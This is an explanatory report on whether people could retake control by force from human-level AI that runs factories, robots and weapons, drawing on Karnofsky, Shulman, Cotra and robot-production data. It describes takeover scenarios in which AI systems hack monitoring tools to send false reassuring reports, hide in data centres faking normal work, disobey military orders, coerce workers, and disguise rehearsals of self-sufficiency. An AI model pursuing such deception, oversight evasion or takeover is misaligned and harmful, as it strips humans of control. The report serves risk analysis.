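# Whether humans could retake control by force from human-level AI that holds robots and weapons

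## The question, its assumptions and what would count as success

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a takeover is an event in which AI systems gain power over people against their will. Much of that writing asks how a takeover could begin and how to prevent one. This report asks whether people could take power back by force afterwards, if AI systems already ran the automated factories, flew the drones, did the policing and no longer followed human instructions.

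Whether humans could retake control by force depends a lot on how clever the machines are. The question is easier to study if they are only about as good as people, because there is little to analyse about an opponent that outthinks every human general and invents weapons nobody has imagined.

Human-level AI here means AI that does intellectual work about as well as skilled people. It has no superhuman strategy and no technology that people could not develop themselves. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that Anthropic's newest model was "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested that model and five others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

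The AI controller is the AI system, or group of systems, that commands the factories, robots and weapons in the conflict. It might be many copies of one model, or several models acting together. Retaking control means people regain the power to direct the AI systems or switch them off, and still have a functioning society to govern.

Success requires a functioning society because people could defeat the machines and destroy their own society in the process. A war could end with people regaining control, meaning they have shut down the AI controller or brought it back under orders, and the power stations, farms and hospitals still work. It could also end in mutual ruin, where people destroy the machines along with the grids and supply chains that kept everyone alive, or where each side wrecks what the other needs.

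People could also survive without control. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) that this is a real possibility. He said victorious AI systems might need very few resources to let humans live well on Earth, so long as humans could not expand or threaten the AI's plans. He was disagreeing with researchers who think that everyone would certainly die. Extinction remains possible too, but a resistance that only prevented extermination would still have failed to retake control.

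### What the human-level assumption leaves out

Assuming that the AI is human-level rules out two common elements of takeover stories. One is the plan that no human could understand. When Science Focus asked the military analyst Paul Scharre about humanity's chances if an AI declared war, he asked in reply whether chimpanzees could win a war against humans. The comparison only works if the machines are far cleverer than people, as is clear from his other example of chess programs that the best grandmasters cannot beat.

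In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview, Patel raised a version of the same point with the researcher Carl Shulman. He asked why we should expect anyone to describe a takeover in detail, when a strong chess program will beat you even though you can't say in advance how. Shulman answered that we can still examine the channels open to an AI, such as hacking, control of robots and bargaining with human factions, and ask how much leverage each would give an AI at least as able as effective human politicians. The chess objection is much weaker for human-level AI, because a good human staff could in principle think of anything the AI controller thinks of.

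The other omission is nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines or engineered organisms that copy themselves and build things to order. Shulman thought these might be feasible and would make a takeover much easier, because they would multiply without factories or supply chains. But he largely left them aside in favor of methods that need less invention and that fewer people doubt. Human-level AI still has the ordinary advantages of software. It does not tire, it can run faster than a person thinks, and anyone with the hardware can copy it.

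### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky's argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) centres on copying AI systems. He set aside why they would want to fight, supposed that humans "for some weird reason" keep building systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and asked what would follow. By defeat he meant that people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", so his definition includes survival without control.

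Earlier treatments relied on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers: an AI that redesigns itself, manipulates people at will, plans better than anyone and develops weapons that no army can match. Karnofsky did not dismiss this possibility but thought the danger did not depend on it. The AI he considers can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer. A year later he told Wiblin and Harris that the entire case for extreme concern could rest on AI that is never smarter than the most capable humans, provided there is a great deal of it.

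How much? The estimate rests on a gap between two costs. Training a model, the process that creates it, takes an enormous amount of computing, while running a finished copy takes comparatively little. Karnofsky adapted his figures from Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 forecast that estimated the computing needs of human-level AI from comparisons with brains and evolution. He assumed about 10³⁰ FLOP for training (floating-point operations, the elementary sums that a chip performs) and about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run one copy. Whoever trained the model could then turn the same computing power over to running it:

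10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is several hundred million copies, each working for about a year. Karnofsky compared this to over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and something like 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He meant it as a starting point. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware, and they could research how to run more copies on the hardware they had, which might take the population into the billions.

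He compared the threat to a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as Earth's, who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argued that people would be right to worry about them, and should worry about a large population of AI systems without bodies for the same reason.

The analogy is a good reason to think that something without a body can do harm, but it is less useful for judging a war. The people on the other planet can hack, trade, bribe and advise, but they can act on Earth only through someone else's hands or machines. The comparison with the US military has the same limitation, because it compares unarmed copies with armed personnel. Several hundred million extra minds would make planning, engineering and analysis abundant, but steel, electricity and ammunition would be as scarce as before, at least at first.

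Karnofsky expected a large AI population to find some place safe from shutdown and build up its strength from there. It might use property rented by human allies, or a company's own data centre, where it would fake signs of normal work. He granted that people could make this harder by unplugging servers. He also expected people to supply most of that strength themselves, because AI is profitable and companies would spread it through the economy. They might well let it operate cars, robots, military drones and aircraft. The question of retaking control starts when AI already has these machines and weapons.

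Another common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will hold one another in check. Karnofsky answered that this does not help if AI systems collectively have different aims from humans and are willing to coordinate. What matters then is only how the total numbers and resources of the AI systems compare with those of the humans. This follows from his premise, but the premise assumes a lot. If a good share of AI systems stayed loyal to humans, people would have help from human-level AI, and the conflict would look more like a war between two alliances that each included humans and AI systems.

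Several of Karnofsky's inputs are now dated. In 2022 he placed human-level AI around 2036 and called that "soonish", while the forecast he was using, Cotra's Bio Anchors, centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from early 2026, described the 2050s date as no longer plausible and gave expectations ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year. The actual improvement was about 200 percent a year, a tripling.

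If human-level AI arrives earlier, the problem is more urgent, but there would be fewer copies of the AI, because the number of copies in Karnofsky's calculation is proportional to the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run as of mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 2,000 times smaller than the run Karnofsky assumed. If each copy needs as much computing as he assumed, the computing that went into Grok 4 would run only about 160,000 copies for a year. Training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, and at that pace they would reach Karnofsky's 10³⁰ FLOP nearly five years after Grok 4. His assumption about how much computing each copy needs is also uncertain. Since about 2024, developers have improved models a lot by letting them compute for longer on each problem, so the first systems to match skilled people may need a lot of computing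 to run, and there may be fewer of them as a result.

In 2025 Epoch AI made a more direct estimate from the hardware that OpenAI already had for running models. It estimated that GPT-5 produced around 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. If a person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, that output equals 80 million workers. A second method, based on the tokens GPT-5 needs for software tasks of known length, gives 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These estimates cover only tasks that the models could already do. Karnofsky's number is at the very top of that range. OpenAI has kept adding hardware, so the 2025 figure is probably too low now.

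A headcount also leaves out how fast each AI thinks. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million copies by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. That forecast is for superintelligent AI, so it goes beyond the human-level case.

The difference between 7 million planners and 300 million probably matters less to the outcome of a war than it seems. Either number is far more than any general staff has ever had, and few armies have lost because they had too few staff officers. Even with Karnofsky's numbers corrected, a limited version of his argument holds, namely that the AI controller would not be short of competent minds. Whether it would be short of anything else depends on what it controls when the fighting starts.

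### Shulman's early and late cases

The takeover that Shulman described to Patel begins quietly, inside computers. The tools that people use to train, monitor and correct AI are software, and a capable AI might hack the machines they run on, or might have helped to design them. After that, people can lose control without knowing it, while they keep receiving reports that all is well.

If the AI systems make their attempt early, they have tremendous thinking power but hardly any physical power. People can still destroy the servers, because large server farms are few and easy to identify. An early attempt therefore has to rely on methods that depend more on knowledge than on equipment, such as cyberattacks, stolen money, deals with human factions, or the threat of an engineered pathogen to deter governments from bombing the data centres. Shulman said that the earliest phases would be the most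 vulnerable. He added that an AI might still move early because a later generation of AI might be about to replace it, or because it might fear discovery while it waited.

If the AI systems wait, companies and governments keep building chip factories, computers and robots with AI's help. Rivalry between states gives them a reason to arm the machines. A country that is a year or two ahead can hold off from building a robot army that might one day overthrow it. When its rivals catch up, each side fears being helpless against the other, and both stop holding back. Eventually somebody gives a command to a largely automated military and, in Shulman's words, "the order is not obeyed". There may be no battle at that moment. Shulman added that even without a formal military, the AI would be operating the industry, which could serve much the same purpose.

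This picture fits human-level AI somewhat less well. Shulman imagined machines building a dominant military in perhaps a few months, after an explosion in AI capability had sped up both research and robot production. AI that is only as good as skilled people might take much longer, which would give people more time to notice. He also stressed that the conspiracy would be difficult, because while people still hold the servers, AI systems must keep producing whatever human evaluators reward, including good-looking plans for suppressing a robot rebellion. No human plotters have ever had to work under that constraint. In 2023 he put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five, counting both early and late attempts.

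But if the late case does arrive, it is hard because the AI controls much of the force that people would normally use to compel obedience. A government can send loyal troops against a mutinous general. To stop a data centre, a technician can cut the power, and an air force can bomb the building as a last resort. In the late case, many of those troops and aircraft are the machines that have stopped obeying orders. People would have to start with whatever lies outside the automated system: human soldiers, older weapons, and their knowledge of how the plants and grids work. The AI would have factories that could replace its losses. The further automation had gone, the more people would depend for food and power on the system they had to attack, so a military victory could easily ruin both sides.

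Shulman thought the late case was hopeless. He told Patel that an insurgency would fail and that anyone who headed off a takeover would have done so much earlier. His view puts the point of no return, after which no feasible human effort would retake control, before the order that the AI disobeys.

That may be right, but it does not follow from the disobedience alone, since an army that refuses orders can still run out of spare parts. Shulman acknowledged that global supply chains would constrain an AI that revealed its intentions early, but said they would protect people much less if the AI hid its intentions until people had built automated industry for it. The cases between these two remain unresolved. An AI that commands a million drones but relies on human miners, electricians and repair crews is a very different enemy from a self-sufficient AI, which could maintain and expand its own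 hardware, energy supply and robots without human labour.

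## What an AI-run force would still need from people

An AI controller with a million drones can keep fighting only as long as something repairs the drones, replaces the ones it loses and supplies its chips with power. Nearly every stage of that work currently depends on people.

### From the quartz mine to the robot

The controller runs on chips, which wear out. The research group AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, at about five to seven years. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, traced the main steps in replacing one. Someone has to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print the circuit patterns), construct buildings for the chips, and build power stations to run them. Chip factories also use up special materials such as helium, which they cannot easily do without.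 In April, Newsday (2026) reported that war in the Middle East had disrupted helium supplies. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix expected little effect on its output because it had been buying from a wider range of suppliers.

Robots need a second supply chain, for motors, batteries, sensors and metal, and they need regular repair. Both supply chains start at mines and depend on transport and on an electricity grid that people operate.

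Some manufacturing steps already run without anyone present. Robots have been assembling other robots in an unlit factory near Mount Fuji since 2001, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). But the factory, owned by the Japanese company FANUC, does only final assembly and still needs parts and power from outside.

The chip supply chain is also vulnerable to disruptions outside advanced technology. In June 2026, ready-mixed concrete drivers in South Korea went on strike and disrupted construction of new fabs for Samsung and SK Hynix (Chen, 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*). Existing fabs can run without fresh concrete, so a strike like this slows expansion long before it reduces output.

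### Refusing to work

As long as the AI needs people for even one necessary step, those people can weaken it by refusing to work. A 2026 pay dispute at Samsung gives a rough idea of what such a refusal can do in a highly automated industry.

On 23 April many of Samsung's chip workers skipped a night shift after a protest. Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (2026) reported union figures showing that production during that shift fell 58 percent for foundry chips, which Samsung makes to other companies' designs, and 18 percent for memory chips. According to the market research firm TrendForce, these figures count wafer transfers inside the plants rather than finished chips. TrendForce also reported a 74.3 percent drop on one foundry line.

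The union was already planning an 18-day strike from 21 May. Yang and Jin (2026) reported in *Samsung Elec set to be hit by major strike on Thursday* that 48,000 workers were ready to walk out. Analysts disagreed about how much the strike would matter, and some expected a limited effect because memory plants are so automated (UPI, 2026). The government threatened emergency arbitration, which would have blocked the strike for 30 days. Samsung avoided the strike by agreeing to pay bonuses. Sobhan (2026) reported in *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* that around 78,000 employees became eligible for roughly $370,000 each, or nearly $29 billion in all.

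That gives people who mostly look after machines a lot of leverage, but the way the dispute ended suggests that an AI controller with money could pay the few workers it can't replace and ignore everyone else. The deal favoured the chip workers. South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers as anger, feud mount* (2026) described a hundredfold gap between their bonuses and those of colleagues who make phones and appliances. The largest union lost so many members after the talks that it reportedly no longer represented a majority of the workforce, according to Fan's *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (2026).

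Samsung's workers bargained under the protection of law, but an AI controller that ran the police could punish anyone who stayed at home. A general strike would also hurt people first, because households would be in trouble within days if crews at power stations and water works stopped, while the controller's chips would last for years. People would have the advantage in narrower strikes, limited to industries that supply AI chips or robot motors and that nobody relies on for basic needs.

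Automation concentrates this leverage in fewer tasks before removing it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that if people still had to do one task in every 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, since everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. Binder was explaining why a few tasks that machines could not yet do would not hold back growth, but if workers were unwilling to do them, those tasks could hold back the whole enlarged economy. Binder expects that machines would probably have learned the last tasks by the time the economy had grown that much, and warns that citizens lose their hold over a state that no longer needs their labour and taxes. Korean unions may have noticed the problem. The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) reported that they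 were asking for job protection against AI as well as for bonuses.

### Self-sufficient AI and three milestones

Once AI is self-sufficient, people can no longer threaten the controller's survival by refusing to work. Cotra's test for self-sufficiency is whether the AI population could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This requires machinery as well as ability, so an AI that knows how to run a power station does not qualify if people still do the maintenance and there are no robots to take over. Cotra expected only a short gap between AI being able to do the work and actually doing it, because companies in the AI supply chain would hurry to hand the work over. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she doubted that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

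She added that AI systems might take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical work, so dependence does not guarantee that people can win a conflict. She also thought there would probably be a period when nobody could tell how replaceable the last human workers were. Workers who went on strike then would not know whether they were stopping the controller or only hindering it, and the controller might not know either, unless it had already tried to manage without them.

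Later in 2026, Planned Obsolescence published a finer scale with three milestones, which Cotra calls adequacy, parity and supremacy. They compare what a sector produces with and without people. Let Y(people, AI) be output with both at work, Y(0, AI) output after removing the people, and Y(people, 0) output after removing the AI.

| Milestone | Condition | If everyone refused to work |
|---|---|---|
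| Adequacy | Y(0, AI) is above zero | Output would fall to a trickle |
| Parity | Y(0, AI) is above Y(people, 0) | Output would fall, but by less than if the AI stopped |
| Supremacy | Y(0, AI) is above Y(people, AI) | Output would rise |

Farming has not reached even adequacy. It would probably lose well over 90 percent of its yield without machines, but it would lose all of it without people, because the tractors would sit idle. The two losses add up to more than 100 percent because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra's example of supremacy is chess, where a human partner can now only make the program play worse.

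Self-sufficiency falls somewhere between adequacy and supremacy. A machine economy that can produce a little without people has reached adequacy, but it will still run down if it produces less than it loses to wear. If it produces more than it loses, it can survive a strike, although the strike might slow its growth. People still have something to withhold until the machines reach supremacy, when human help no longer adds anything.

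Cotra applies the scale separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from chip fabs to power plants. She thought adequacy in research was very close and would not have been shocked if AI had already reached it. She expected parity perhaps a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. The outcome of a war depends more on production than on research, because an AI that designs excellent models still needs somebody to replace a burnt-out power transformer.

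### Cotra and Lee on when people become unnecessary

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debated Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written for years about self-driving cars and robots, in 2026. Cotra said that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within 10 years. Lee put the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

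Lee expected that even after someone builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, it would take another 10 to 20 years before there were hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones. His example was Starship, a company he had visited six years earlier, whose small wheeled robots worked outdoors delivering lunches on a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspected that repairs, the need for human support and thin profits had held them back.

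Cotra thought robots were not yet very useful mainly because the AI controlling them was not good enough. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. Lee thought the robots' bodies were also poor, especially the hands.

They also disagreed about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up on the job and never write down. Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on much of this know-how, because automating those jobs is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and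 improve by trial and error.

Cotra's first answer seems stronger here than in Lee's thought experiment, because an AI controller that already ran the fab would have years of sensor readings and repair records, and would have watched the engineers at work. Her second answer is weaker when AI is only human-level, since Lee's estimate of decades also applies to capable people with textbooks. Copying helps, because one copy can pass on what it learns to all the others, but it does not shorten the time needed to make a test batch of chips. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, objected that automating a leading chip fab would be lucrative, but there may be much less money in automating the obscure suppliers behind it. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would have to cover those jobs.

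AI Impacts also argues that an AI that had never run its whole supply chain alone would be risking its existence on untested skills, and that people would spot a rehearsal much more easily than hidden intentions. A commenter objected that the piece did not seriously try to solve these problems from the AI's side and so missed obvious partial solutions. One is that a rehearsal need not look suspicious. If companies are paying to automate fabs and power stations anyway, each successful step would also serve as a test.

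Lee's example of the repair problem was a robot that works for a week and then goes back to the factory because a motor in its elbow has worn out, which no business would buy. Businesses prefer a simpler machine that does 90 percent of the job beside a person who carries the boxes, and Lee expected this arrangement to last a long time. But much of his case concerns what is profitable. An AI controller fighting for survival could accept robots that no company would buy, much as governments at war accept costs that would ruin a business. It might also accept slow, old-fashioned ways of making chips, since today's supply chains are designed for low cost rather than simplicity. Lee conceded part of this, saying that an AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could keep repairing or replacing ones that broke down every week.

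Lee thought a thousand would be far too few, because so many of the remaining jobs are scattered. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, or crawl under a building to connect one. If the controller needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines there can't. Even if robots did 99 percent of each job, every site would still need a person. This seems to be Lee's best argument, because it does not depend on profit or on anybody's secret know-how. Robots could eventually cover the sites too, but the controller would need a great many of them in difficult places, and more robots to go out and repair them.

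Cotra's forecast also assumes that AI's general intelligence will increase greatly, and she counts a second route to self-sufficiency through radically new technology such as tiny self-copying machines. Neither applies to human-level AI, so an AI controller that stays at that level should take longer to become self-sufficient than she forecasts. It would probably still take less than Lee's 50 years if people had spent the previous decade automating industry for it.

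### Workers with earpieces

The controller could survive while still far from self-sufficient if it could use people for physical work. Cotra asked Lee about a society in which human workers wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever the AI tells them. Lee agreed that this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, although he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of people, while Lee thought they would need tens of millions. Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. She wanted researchers to work out this number and track it as it fell, because once it reached thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

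Workers have less leverage when an AI can instruct them through an earpiece and watch them through a camera. An engineer who understands an unreliable machine is hard to replace, and also hard to supervise, because a guard can't tell an honest diagnosis from a lazy one. But if the AI has the know-how, it can rely on easily replaced workers who only follow spoken instructions, and check through the camera that they have carried them out. A strike by a few hundred specialists would then no longer stop the work. Most of the people who could do the job at all would have to refuse, including those who were hungry or frightened.

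An AI force's dependence on human labour would not have to be permanent. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI better than any human expert at remote work could probably use human labour to build robots for itself, then take over making its own chips within perhaps a year or a couple of years. Human-level AI would probably be slower, but it could also have people build the machines that replace their labour, after which their refusal to work would no longer harm it.

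AI Impacts was more doubtful, because the controller would have to win over or coerce all the relevant people in many countries, not just a chosen few. That is an obstacle while expertise is spread across the world's supply chains, but it gets smaller as AI learns the expert's part of each job.

### A fleet without spare parts

How long the controller could wait for people to give in depends on how fast its machines wear out. Suppose it has a million robots, with no spares and no new production. Suppose also that every working robot has the same chance of breaking down on any given day, whatever its age, and that the average working life is two years. The number left after t years is then

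N(t) = 1,000,000 × e^(−t/2)

This leaves about 607,000 robots working after one year, 368,000 (37 percent) after two years and 82,000 (8 percent) after five. Chips would last longer. If they last six years on average, the middle of AI Impacts' range, 43 percent would still work after five years. So the controller would keep much of its ability to think after losing most of its robots.

The two-year figure is only an illustration, and combat would shorten it. Assuming a steady chance of failure is also a simplification. If all the robots were the same age and wore out in the same way, the fleet would stay close to full strength for most of the two years and then lose most of its robots quickly.

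Stockpiles would delay the decline. A full fleet of a million robots loses 500,000 a year, so 500,000 complete spares would keep it at full strength for one more year, provided they did not deteriorate in storage. A controller that planned ahead could store several years' worth, though a stockpile that large might make people suspicious.

Scavenging parts would slow the decline. If mechanics could build one working robot from every two broken ones, the fleet would shrink half as fast, as if robots lasted four years on average. About 61 percent would remain after two years and 29 percent after five. But this works only if different parts fail in different robots. If the elbow motor fails in every robot, as in Lee's example, the wrecks will have no working elbow motors to reuse.

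Coerced labour has a bigger effect than either, because it can stop the decline altogether. If forced workers and partly automated plants keep building robots, the fleet shrinks or grows until breakdowns match production, at twice the number built each year. With 100,000 new robots a year, the fleet of a million would fall to about 266,000 after five years and eventually settle at 200,000. Holding it at a million would take 500,000 a year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) notes that large-scale output depends on building factories and on the supply of components.

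The formula also shows that adequacy alone would be worth little. Machines that could build 1,000 robots a year without human help would have reached adequacy, but they could sustain a fleet of only 2,000. A labor strike would eventually defeat a controller in that position if it held, but the strikers would have to hold out for years. After five years, they would still face about 84,000 working robots.

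## How many robots there could be, how soon, and how capable

An AI controller would need half a million new robots a year to keep a million working if each lasts two years. Companies installed more than that in 2025, over 600,000 industrial robots, which brought the number in operation to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' September 2026 release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most of these are fixed arms that weld, lift or paint, so a controller could use them to make weapons but couldn't send them anywhere.

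### Robots of all kinds, and robots that could fight

Totals that include service robots are larger but even less useful for judging a war. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports the federation's service robot figures for 2025. Consumers bought almost 34.2 million, mainly household machines. Businesses bought nearly 250,000, almost half of them for moving or delivering goods.

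*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, puts the combined number of mobile robots, self-driving vehicles and drones in the millions, far more than all the civilian and military staff of the US federal government. That total suits the paper's question of how many machines an attacker might hijack. It is a much poorer guide to the size of a potential robot army, because it includes machines such as delivery carts and crop-spraying drones, which can do harm but can't hold a town or repair each other.

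| Kind of robot | Latest count | Use to an AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million in operation | Production, at fixed sites |
| Professional service robots | Nearly 250,000 sold in 2025 | Moving supplies over smooth ground |
| Consumer robots | 34.2 million sold in 2025 | Very little, apart from cameras and microphones |
| Humanoids | Over 38,000 shipped in January to September 2026 | Potentially general labour, but so far mostly shows and research |

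The number of industrial robots has more than doubled in seven years. It grew 9 percent in 2025, and at that rate it would double again in eight years. The federation expects annual installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Its earlier forecast for 2025, which Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* gives as 575,000, was only about 4 percent too low.

### Humanoid robots

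Humanoid robots deserve separate treatment because people built most tools, vehicles and buildings to fit human bodies. A robot of roughly that shape could, in principle, do the scattered jobs for which an AI in control would otherwise depend on people.

For 2025, the federation counted about 7,000 humanoid robots, the consultancy Omdia 13,000 and the research firm Counterpoint 16,000. Much of the gap comes from differing definitions. The federation counts only robots taller than 140 cm, which excludes the child-sized G1, the main product of the Chinese maker Unitree. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) notes that the federation's figure also leaves out consumer and military models.

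The firms also disagree about individual makers' shipments. Omdia estimated that Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025 (CGTN, 2026). Counterpoint gave Tesla nearly 5 percent of the market (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), which would be close to 800 robots. The table combines Omdia's figures for 2025, which TechNode (2026) also reported, with Counterpoint's for the first half of 2026, from The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* and ifeng Tech's *2026上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300% 前五均为中国厂商* (2026).

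| Maker | 2025 (Omdia) | First half of 2026 (Counterpoint) |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | About 9,700 |
| Unitree | 4,200 | Over 7,000 |
| Galbot | Not listed | Over 1,100 |
| UBTech | 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Leju | 150 to 500 | 650 |
| Tesla, Figure AI, Agility | 150 to 500 each | Outside the top five |
| All makers | About 13,000 | Over 22,000 |

*Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives other counts for the same half-year, ranging from 19,100 to over 30,000. The highest covers Chinese makers alone. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports nearly 25,000, a figure from the market researcher IDC. All these counts show very fast growth, with Chinese makers far ahead.

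Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of the year, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). That is about as many robots as there are soldiers in two or three army divisions, but hardly any of them could fight. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of the year. Only 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics, so factories and warehouses received perhaps 4,000 humanoids in six months. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in parks and shops.

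In August, Counterpoint expected makers to ship just over 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026. That now looks too low, since they need to ship only 12,000 more to reach it. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reported a forecast of 60,000 for the year, rising to 500,000 by 2030. Bank of America expected 90,000, rising to 1.2 million by 2030. To reach 90,000 on Counterpoint's count, makers would have to ship 52,000 in the last three months of 2026, more than three times as many as in the previous three. The bank may be counting robots that Counterpoint leaves out, but if not, its 2026 forecast is probably far too high.

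The market forecasts for 2030 imply that humanoid shipments will double about every 13 months (Bank of America) or every 16 months (the lower forecast), even though neither forecast assumes human-level AI. But shipments are starting from a very small number, which makes doubling easier.

Price is unlikely to keep the number of robots low. Unitree's G1 costs about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell the full-size Optimus at $20,000. Binder calculated that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of one worker on $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The calculation leaves out repairs and electricity and assumes the robot can do the job.

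### Binder's calculation of how fast machines could multiply

Binder estimated how fast robots would multiply once robots did the work of building them. Past sales can't show this, so Binder used input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. A government asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and compiles the answers into a table. One entry might give the amount of electricity aluminium smelters use, and another the amount of aluminium aircraft makers use. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry has.

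Binder took the US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and supposed that robots and chips did all the work. Robots and chips then become goods that the economy makes for itself, like steel. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. In a simple form, the condition is

x = Ax + gBx

where x is the yearly output of every industry, A is what each industry uses up per unit of output (including wear on its machines), B is the equipment and buildings it needs per unit of yearly output, and g is the growth rate. Everything the economy makes either replaces what production used up or adds new capacity.

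For example, suppose an economy's only product is machines. Its factories make 100 machines a year, use up 50 in doing so, and need 72 on the factory floor. The 50 left over can expand capacity at a rate of 50 ÷ 72, or 0.69 a year. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.69, which is one year. If the same output needed 144 machines on the floor, the doubling time would be two years.

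Using the real tables, Binder found that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. The calculation does not depend on new technology or on AI smarter than people, so it fits the human-level case well. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes and there are too few workers to staff many more factories.

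The result also holds under less favourable assumptions. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. If it stopped using fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so more expensive ores would make little difference.

Robots and chips also account for so little of total output that making them ten times as expensive would barely change the growth rate. This weakens Lee's point about worn-out elbow motors, because a robot that lasts a tenth as long costs about ten times as much per year of work, and the automated economy could apparently afford that. It would still need robots capable of doing the work, including replacing the motors.

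### Starting from today's factories

The yearly doubling describes an economy that is already fully automated, and today's economy is far from that. Binder modelled the transition separately, with a simpler table of 71 sectors. In that model, total output would take several years to double. Electricity would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

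Binder expected investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers during this boom, and thought more people might take factory jobs. If so, the machines would be multiplying fastest while they still relied heavily on human workers. That would be a good time for people to withhold their labour, but few might see a reason to because wages would be high.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had reached a similar doubling time by cruder methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they presented as a rough research note. Their first method estimates how long factories would take to produce as much value as their own equipment and buildings are worth. US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, which implies about two years. They then divided that time by between two and four, because they expected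 very clever AI to run the factories better, and arrived at a year or less.

Their second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could earn back the cost of building it. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average pace might earn six times that, or $240,000. If it costs $100,000 to build, it pays for itself in five months. But that price covers rent on existing factory space, not the new factories that such a fast-growing fleet would quickly need. Allowing for new factories raised the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management might then halve it, again to about a year or less.

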